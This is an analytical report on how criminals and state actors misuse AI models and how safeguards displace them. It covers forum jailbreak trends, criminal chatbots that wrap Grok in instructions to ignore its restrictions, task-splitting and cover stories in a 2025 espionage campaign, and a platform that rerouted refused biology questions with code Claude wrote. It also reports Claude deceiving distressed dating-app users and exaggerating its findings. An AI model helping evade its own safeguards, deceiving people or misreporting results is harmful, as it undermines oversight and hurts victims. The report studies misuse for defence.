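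These findings describe what forum users got out of AI, which was much less than the models could do. For example, Fable 5 found several software vulnerabilities for Amazon's researchers in June 2026. Safeguards may explain part of the gap, but so may users' lack of skill, or of interest in anything that takes longer than running an old script.

AI made the most difference to schemes that earn little per attempt and depend on volume, such as spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams. Even there, competition soon cut into profits. Google's AI summaries drew readers away from spam websites. Romance scammers reported that potential victims had become warier and some now talked to companion chatbots instead. A few scammers went back to slower, more personal conversations, for which they could charge more.

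In these trades, saturation limited growth at least as much as safeguards did. Use of a criminal method can therefore level off without any new action by defenders, so a plateau does not necessarily mean that security has improved.

Hughes and colleagues suspect that AI may eventually affect cybercrime most through unemployment. From mid-2025, forum users increasingly worried about losing programming work, and by 2026 many reported falling prices and fewer freelance jobs. If legitimate work becomes scarce, skilled programmers may turn to fraud, which safeguards on AI models would not prevent.

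### Jailbreaks on the forums

Interest in purpose-built criminal chatbots fell after early 2024, and discussion shifted to jailbreaking mainstream ones. Some early attempts succeeded, but in late 2024 forum users began to complain that working jailbreaks were scarce and short-lived. Many said the Chinese model DeepSeek had lighter safeguards than American models. Others turned to open-weight models, even though these gave weaker answers. In 2026 jailbreaking was still a major topic, and the methods had become more elaborate.

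Hughes and colleagues call this compelling evidence that safeguards make it harder for beginners to misuse AI at scale. The earlier calculation of jailbreak lifetimes shows how that could happen. If a jailbreak lasts five days and its user needs ten more days to find the next one, the user has access only a third of the time. A hobbyist can tolerate that, but it would be a serious problem for a business that serves customers every day.

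The evidence is weaker than "compelling" suggests, because people complain when their attempts fail, while someone with a reliable jailbreak has good reason to keep quiet. Complaints might also have increased because more beginners were trying. The study did not time individual jailbreaks, so it can't provide a half-life. Still, the UK AI Security Institute's longer search times and the failure of public jailbreaks in Mai and colleagues' tests are consistent with the study's conclusion.

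*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent check on how much criminals discuss AI, using 373,024 posts and comments from nine fraud-related communities on Dread, a large English-language dark-web forum, from February 2018 to January 2026. Only 0.3% of them mentioned AI, and 62% of those mentions came from one hacking community. A community about attacking banks mentioned AI three times in eight years, and one about money laundering five times.

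The researchers nevertheless write that AI "saturates" the communities where criminals share knowledge, a strange word for a topic that appears in about 1% of posts even in the hacking community. But a search for AI terms misses anyone who uses a chatbot without mentioning it, so the low figure doesn't show that few fraudsters use AI.

The Dread data also offer weak support for Ekblom's idea that a few people innovate and many copy. Sundriyal and colleagues divided fraud into six stages, from acquiring technical tools to laundering the proceeds, and found that the 8.8% of accounts active in three or more stages wrote 48.4% of the content. But part of this concentration is automatic, since people who post more often have more chances to appear in several stages, and prolific posters aren't necessarily inventors.

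### Criminal chatbots for sale

Researchers can try to buy criminal chatbots as well as read forum posts about them. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) examined 212 criminal AI services and projects from 2023. Fourteen were commercial services found among 13,353 listings on underground markets and forums. The other 198 were chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two public websites for building and sharing them.

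The sellers and builders generally had not developed their own AI models. Lin and colleagues identified eight underlying models, some of them jailbroken commercial models and others "uncensored" open-weight ones. The commercial services cost between $5 and $199, while one piece of traditional malware sold for $399.

WormGPT, the best-known service, received at least $28,325 in cryptocurrency in under two months. That is evidence of demand, but it doesn't show that the product worked. The researchers paid for WormGPT and two other services but never received access, and other WormGPT buyers reported similar experiences.

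Of the nine services that Lin and colleagues obtained, only four still worked in March 2024. Three had stopped because OpenAI retired the old models they depended on, and two because their websites had shut down. The researchers do not attribute any of the five failures to a patch. OpenAI's routine product changes affected offenders without being aimed at them, just as supermarkets changed shoplifting. Of the 25 advertisements for the services, 24 were still online, so counting advertisements would have overestimated how many services worked.

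The trade continued under old and new names. In 2025, The Record reported that newer products called WormGPT typically cost €60 to €100 a month and were adapted from existing models. The security company Rapid7 describes many of the services on sale by 2026 as short-lived, deceptive or rebranded, though it considers the demand real.

The most detailed recent case is Kriminal, a chatbot that anyone could find through Google in August 2026. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* reports that its sellers offered a free version and four subscriptions at $12.99 to $99 a month. The sellers claimed not to be reselling a jailbroken model, but the website's code listed xAI's Grok model as the main source of its answers, and every request included added instructions to ignore the model's restrictions.

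*Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (Todd) links the service to Grok through its code and the chatbot's own statement that it was Grok, and to Claude through the code alone. The evidence for Grok is not fully consistent, since the code lists versions of Grok 3 but the chatbot identified itself as Grok 4. The code is better evidence because a chatbot's operators can make it give any name.

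Kriminal's sellers claimed more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. If both figures are accurate, the average user had sent about eight messages, which suggests people were trying the tool out more than running a criminal business with it. ThreatDown, which sells security products, nevertheless calls Kriminal one of the most popular tools in the market.

ThreatDown argues that a service like this is hard to shut down because its hosting, payments and AI come from different companies, each of which sees only its own part. But relying on these suppliers also makes the service vulnerable. Most requests go through xAI, which could cut off every customer at once by patching the jailbreak or closing the account. The sellers could then open another account, much as most booter operators were back online within days of a police seizure. The booters still lost most of their visitors, and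 it would be useful to know whether the same happens to criminal chatbots.

### Resold accounts and the price of access

Other sellers offer ordinary access to mainstream models, without a jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues found people reselling accounts on the forums. By the summer of 2026 this trade had grown enough that *Free Tokens for Sale*, a report by the login security company Okta, described more than half a dozen services as only a fraction of the total. One of them sold access to Claude for roughly 5–15% of the normal price, according to *Poison Claude* (Bennett, 2026).

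The sellers can charge so little because they often don't pay for the access. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes criminals who hijack other people's accounts or exploit free trial credits. Gizmodo's *There's a New Black Market Just for Stolen ChatGPT and Claude Logins* reports that some vendors offer round-the-clock support and money-back guarantees.

Buyers take a risk too. Okta warns that a seller may deliver a weaker model than advertised, or read and sell the buyer's requests. Hughes and colleagues saw scams offering fake access to Claude increase notably in 2026.

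Much of the demand for discount AI tokens has little to do with crime. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* reports that Chinese-language offers outnumber English ones, and that Okta thinks users in China are very probably getting around regional restrictions.

A stolen account also gets its user past fewer safeguards than a jailbreak does. It can get around a ban or a regional restriction, but the same filters still check every request. The main exception would be an account at an organisation approved to use a less restricted model such as Mythos. That account would be worth much more to a criminal.

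Hughes and colleagues suggest measuring some safeguards by the prices criminals charge for getting round them. In 2023, for example, one seller charged $1 for a fake nude image of a real person, or $75 for 90. Customers' willingness to pay suggests that safeguards stopped most people from making such images themselves. In early 2026, Grok's image generator let ordinary users make sexualised images of real people, which presumably pushed down the price of such services.

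Prices have been informative before. The street price of a cloned phone fell as cloning software spread. But prices can also fall because computing gets cheaper, more sellers compete or the product is fake. The published prices of criminal chatbots show no clear trend from 2023 to 2026, and the products differ too much to compare. To track prices reliably, researchers would need to buy a comparable service every few months, check that it worked and record the price.

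### Reported crime after ChatGPT

Forums are an indirect measure of harm, so it makes sense to check whether reported crime rose when AI became widely available. *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime* (Luu and Samuel, 2025) compares reports from before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The reports cover malicious internet addresses, from the website AbuseIPDB, and cryptocurrency scams, from the website Chainabuse. Both datasets end in October 2023.

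Their method, an interrupted time series, fits one straight line to the weeks before an event and another to the weeks after it:

reports per week = a + b × week + c × after + d × weeks since the event

Here a is the starting level and b is the weekly trend before the event. The term "after" is 0 before the event and 1 from then on, so c measures any sudden jump, and d measures how much the weekly trend changed. The table gives the results, with the levels before the release calculated from the fitted lines.

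| Reports per week | Level just before release | Sudden jump (c) | Change in weekly trend (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious internet addresses | About 4.6 million | +1.12 million | −16,670 |
| Cryptocurrency scams | About 950 | +722 | +10 |

Reports of malicious addresses jumped by about a quarter and reports of cryptocurrency scams by about three-quarters. Both jumps remained statistically significant in a stricter check that accounted for similarity between consecutive weeks. The changes in trend were no longer significant in that check, so the paper's claim of a sustained further rise in cryptocurrency scams is doubtful.

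A jump at one date doesn't show what caused it, because anything else that changed around then could be the cause. The large cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022, for instance, and the news may have prompted more scams or more reports of them. In December, police seized many booter websites, which should have reduced some kinds of attack. Luu and Samuel checked whether the price of Bitcoin explained the rise in scams, but one control can't rule out every other explanation. They acknowledge that causal conclusions call for caution.

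The timing is also odd if AI was the cause. Criminals would have needed to discover ChatGPT, work out how to use it and commit more crimes almost immediately. New technology usually spreads gradually, which would make the trend steeper month after month, but the estimated trend for malicious addresses became flatter. In Dread's money-laundering community, the first mention of AI came 27 months after ChatGPT's release.

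A third problem is that the data are counts of reports, which can rise when a website gains users or more companies connect their security software to it. A better study would add a comparison group, such as similar offences that a chatbot can't help with. It could also repeat the calculation with dozens of invented release dates. If many of those dates produced jumps of a similar size, the jump at ChatGPT's release would be weak evidence that ChatGPT had an effect.

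Crime reports that mention AI directly have a different weakness, which is that victims often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote to them. Sundriyal and colleagues cite FBI figures for 2025 of more than 22,000 complaints involving AI-enabled fraud, with losses of over $893 million. The true numbers could therefore be higher or lower. The figures also don't show whether the fraudsters needed a jailbreak or would have committed the same frauds without AI.

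AI may still have affected crime, since a gradual rise in fraud could easily go unnoticed on forums where AI has become routine. But the two jumps are weak evidence that ChatGPT caused more crime, and even weaker evidence about safeguards, which the study didn't measure.

### Where blocked users go

Reviews of ordinary crime prevention usually find that only some crime is displaced. Nobody has measured displacement for AI by following the same offenders from one service to another. Forums and markets show where some offenders move, and the consequences depend on where they go.

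Forum users who switched from hosted to open-weight models lost speed and quality, so the safeguards on hosted models still made misuse less effective. That benefit will shrink if open models catch up, and it will disappear if any company offers a strong hosted model with weak safeguards.

Some users turn to stolen or resold accounts. The market for these accounts is well documented, but its link to safeguards isn't, because many buyers want cheap access or live where the service isn't available. Users who lose an account can buy a replacement for a tenth of the normal price, so a ban is little more than a nuisance to them. Bans probably work better against a seller like Kriminal than against individuals, because all of the seller's customers lose access at once.

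Offenders can also stick to requests that look harmless, such as ordinary programming questions. Many would have asked these even if the model had no safeguards, so much of this isn't displacement. It may still be the hardest kind of misuse to prevent, because a filter that blocked such questions would also block millions of legitimate programmers.

Returning to older criminal tools is the best outcome for the developer and often for the public. Ready-made scripts and stolen templates existed before ChatGPT, so an offender who goes back to them does about as much harm as before. Judging by the forums, most beginners never really stopped using these tools. If so, crime might not have increased even without the safeguards.

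Misuse therefore probably falls by less than a developer's own records suggest, because some but not all of it moves elsewhere. This is consistent with the prediction of partial displacement, but only a count of misuse across several services could confirm it.

### Who is missing from the forums

Anyone can join the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied, so most posts come from people willing to discuss crime in front of strangers. The study doesn't cover invitation-only groups, and the researchers say some communities may have moved to Discord, Telegram or YouTube. They argue that real gains from AI would have shown up in the forums anyway, because somebody would have started selling the tools or advice.

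That argument is convincing for methods that beginners can use, such as booters and phone-cloning software, which both produced markets of this kind. It is much less convincing when a professional group makes more money by keeping a method to itself. Fraud with cloned voices and faked video is a likely example, since forum users mostly discussed news reports about it, and Hughes and colleagues think more professional operations carry it out.

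States are absent from the forum evidence because an intelligence service has no reason to ask for jailbreaks on a public forum or advertise its successes there. Developers can see some of the activity that doesn't appear on forums, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers surveillance and influence operations as well as fraud and hacking. The forum evidence therefore supports a fairly confident conclusion only about beginners and small-time fraudsters, the people safeguards are most likely to deter.

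## What developers' misuse reports and public incidents show

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish reports on some of the misuse they catch, including misuse by states and others who never post on criminal forums. Most case descriptions end when the developer bans the offender, but a few include what the offender did next.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful.

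The hackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also wrote software that divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless individually. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work.

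The cover story worked long enough for the group to start the campaign, but the sustained activity eventually alerted Anthropic. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them and warned victims. It also improved its cybersecurity classifiers. It has not reported what the group did next.

The hacking campaign was an old crime committed with less human labour, using mostly standard tools that anyone can download. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, estimates that the work would otherwise have taken about ten people. He says the hardest part was building the software around Claude, which people had to do. They also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes exaggerated its findings or claimed to have passwords that didn't work.

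Outside experts wanted more evidence. The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report had no indicators of compromise, traces such as the addresses of attackers' computers that help other organisations check whether they were attacked too. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared these privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks but said outsiders still couldn't tell which tasks AI had accelerated. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) suggests that Claude's unreliability may explain why so few of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

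Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use Claude, an American model whose developer was likely to notice them. She suspected they wanted the publicity. A simpler explanation is that Claude was good at the work and the group could tolerate losing some accounts.

The critics seriously doubt how much AI contributed, but they question the order of events less. By September 2026, Anthropic had found spies, criminals and lone activists working in the same way, some of them using publicly available software to coordinate the AI. That looks like Ekblom's account of pioneers, toolkits and copying, but several groups could also have had the same idea independently, since they all had access to similar models.

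### Offenders who kept going

An offender can go ahead with a plan even after an AI model refuses to help. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

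The refusal therefore delayed the campaign by about two weeks at most. The campaign had little effect. The most-viewed image OpenAI found on one site had 108 views, and the user complained in a report that social media companies had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. Those removals probably limited the campaign more than ChatGPT's refusal did. Smearing a politician through fake accounts is an old tactic. OpenAI learned what happened after the refusal only because the user came back to ChatGPT.

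Anthropic reports that in May 2026 its filters blocked a request for help with a funding application for research on making a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models from countries where Anthropic offers no service. The company banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relays that disguised the users' locations.

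The platform's operator returned within days and changed the platform to send biology questions to other, more permissive models. The operator also added an automated test to check that questions Claude would refuse no longer reached it. Claude wrote much of this code because the operator had described the task as fixing over-refusal.

Displacement is usually partial because finding another target takes effort, but this platform found one for its users. If such services become common, a request blocked by a stricter filter on one model may simply go to another within seconds. Although the evasion was new, the research was of a familiar kind that can also lead to vaccines, and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm.

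The largest case in the Anthropic report concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. This is a normal training method, but Anthropic accuses several Chinese competitors of using it on Claude without permission, through networks of accounts opened with false identities and stolen cards. If this is true, the competitors broke Anthropic's rules by copying Claude and committed ordinary fraud to get access.

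Anthropic says that Alibaba used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts and quickly moved to a second pool when Anthropic banned the first. It counted 151 million exchanges from Alibaba's campaign between May and July 2026. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills in the summer of 2026 but gave up because the filters degraded the results. Its staff switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they thought the safeguards were weaker.

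Zhipu's retreat is the best evidence in these reports that a safeguard can drive away a capable, well-funded opponent. But the evidence comes from the company that built the safeguard, and Zhipu still found something else to copy.

Some of the copying involved repeated moves on both sides. Anthropic hides Claude's full reasoning, which is valuable training material, so competitors looked for ways to recover it. One sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, then used the few that worked in a larger campaign. In Ekblom's terms, this was variation and selection within a single experiment. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic blocked one common technique for new accounts, but it is too early to tell how long the block will work.

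### Old crimes at a new scale

Fraudsters who use AI can rely mostly on familiar methods. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes a network in Cambodia that ran investment and romance scams and fake gambling sites, and impersonated the police. Its members used ChatGPT to write and translate messages, forge documents and keep records of their workers' debts. OpenAI began investigating after a tip from WhatsApp. The network may have contacted hundreds of targets, but OpenAI could not verify the losses.

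AI made a bigger difference to a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Anthropic found more than 4,700 invented personas talking to at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages, an average of up to 94 per person. The studio paid real people to make the video calls, which Claude could not do.

The studio didn't need a jailbreak, because its instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play app. Claude stayed in character in almost every conversation Anthropic sampled. In a few of them, including some in which the user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude's reasoning identified the harm.

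Hacking has changed more. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported malware that uses AI to alter its behaviour while running. In May 2026, Google announced the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google thinks it may have prevented this by finding the exploit.

Anthropic also describes a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, that used Claude to search for flaws in security products around the clock. One automated process produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of such discoveries on criminal forums up to the end of 2025, but the misuse reports suggest that forums are a poor place to look for them.

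AI can also speed up the older contest between malware writers and antivirus companies. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and, if so, modify it until they didn't. This is like automating the search for a new jailbreak after each patch. The method works best against defences that recognise known files, so it should be less effective against defenders who rely on other signs of an attack.

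### Grok's sexualised images

xAI's Grok showed how much misuse can follow when safeguards are weak from the start. From late December 2025, users of the social network X could reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to put the person in a bikini or transparent clothes. Grok often did so without a jailbreak and posted the edited images publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

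On 9 January, X limited image generation through Grok's public account to paying subscribers. Regulators and governments kept pressing X, and in mid-January it said the account would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. The flood of public images subsided, but in tests published in February, Reuters reporters found that Grok's separate chatbot still often produced such images.

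People could already buy fake nude images, but Grok made them free and almost effortless to produce, which resembles a crime harvest. Users generated millions of images in under two weeks, which suggests that refusals by other image generators had been preventing a lot of casual misuse. The comparison with those generators is imperfect, though, because Grok was also built into a social network, which gave users easy access to victims' photographs and an audience.

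### From checking requests to checking people

Filters work badly when a harmful project consists of harmless-looking requests. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian group, but Anthropic says its safeguards were less consistent when the group spread the work over smaller sessions. Two researchers who used Claude to study toxins met little resistance, because the same work can produce medicines. Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer the strongest biological abilities only to trusted users.

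Developers are therefore paying more attention to who is asking. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes a verification programme that lets security professionals keep doing work that Claude might otherwise block. Anthropic can also demand proof of identity from accounts it suspects of reselling access or operating from unsupported countries. It takes the same approach in offering Fable to the public and Mythos to approved organisations, a split it kept in November 2026.

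Restricted access makes a cover story much less useful. The 2025 hackers only had to tell Claude they were security testers, but an applicant for Mythos has to convince Anthropic. Strong filters on the public version also push some users towards weaker models. One researcher planning risky bird flu experiments exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but only with models from its weakest class, which Anthropic judged gave mostly clerical help.

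Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos between December 2025 and August 2026, apart from one distillation case. The public had Fable for only about nine weeks of those nine months, which makes the finding less impressive.

When access depends on identity, offenders have more reason to steal someone else's identity. They usually steal an API key, a password that lets a company's software use a model. In one case, an activist ran a month-long hacking campaign using only stolen keys. In another, criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A stolen key gives the thief free computing power and makes the thief's activity look like the owner's.

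A Russian-speaking group tried to access a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It stole keys from an AI vendor, then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. It tried more than a dozen routes to the model, and all failed.

Some car thieves similarly switched to stealing keys after carmakers introduced immobilisers. A developer can cancel a stolen account much faster than a driver can change a lock, but it has to notice the theft first. That may be hard when the account belongs to an approved security firm, because penetration tests are supposed to look like attacks.

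Much of the burden falls on legitimate users, who have to apply, prove who they are and accept more monitoring. This is easier for a large laboratory than for an independent researcher or a student. Restrictions by country or institution are even cruder. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Monitoring also conflicts with privacy. After the May bans, users of the biology platform could still reach Claude through partners, under arrangements that kept no record of their requests.

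### The defender's own account

The reports leave out offenders developers haven't caught and anyone who uses only a downloaded model. They also rarely show what happens after a ban. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a likely Russian influence operation that returned after an earlier disruption and used ChatGPT to write instructions apparently meant for other companies' video models. A company running one of those models would have seen only the video requests.

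Developers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its examples are the most notable and novel cases, not typical misuse. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) is about Chinese accounts that criticised data centres and, in a related campaign, OpenAI itself. The company gave this activity the lowest impact rating, and most of the posts attracted little or no engagement. OpenAI depends on data centres, so it benefits if readers associate opposition to them with foreign propaganda, although it acknowledges that the public's concerns are real.

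Statistics from banned accounts have similar problems. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They found that the share posing at least a medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, and accept that better detection may explain part of the increase. They also conclude that more offenders are using AI, but a rising share of riskier accounts among those banned can't establish that.

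Still, the reports are more than advertising. A company trying only to look good would not mention that Claude helped an operator evade its own safeguards or kept deceiving people in distress. Anthropic's 2026 report also includes indicators of compromise for several cases, after critics complained in 2025 that these were missing. Some of the evidence comes from other sources. Microsoft, for example, separately described how the Russian-linked group attacked hotel guests.

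The biggest gap is in the dates, as the table shows for the five cases with the clearest sequences.

| Case | First attempt | Detection | Response | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | Not given | Mid-September 2025 | Bans over ten days, better classifiers | Not known |
| Campaign against Takaichi | Mid-October 2025 | Not given | Refusal, later a ban | Went ahead without ChatGPT by the end of October |
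| Biology platform | Not given | May 2026 | Bans, relays taken down | Back within days, then sent refused questions to other models |
| Alibaba | Not given | Not given | First pool of accounts banned | Quickly moved to a second pool |
| Zhipu | Not given | Not given | Filters degraded the results | Switched to models with weaker safeguards |

No case includes enough dates to calculate both how long the offender's method worked and how long the offender took to find a replacement. The biology platform comes closest, since its operator returned "within days". If, hypothetically, each new set of accounts lasted 30 days and took three days to arrange, the operator would have access 91% of the time despite repeated bans.

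A useful public record of a misuse case would list the dates of the first known use, its detection, the patch or ban, and any later attempt by the same offender. It would also show which safeguard failed, whether the offender needed a jailbreak, and what harm outsiders could confirm. Developers could add the total number of bans and how many they later reversed, so that readers could judge how typical a case was and how often bans affected legitimate users.

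Existing catalogues don't fill this gap. MITRE, an American non-profit that tracks hacking techniques, has an entry for the 2025 espionage campaign, but it dates the campaign to September 2025, the month Anthropic detected it. An independent body could hold the full records and publish the dates after a delay, since dates reveal little about how to repeat an attack. RAND's study of secret software flaws could estimate how long the flaws lasted only because it had such records.
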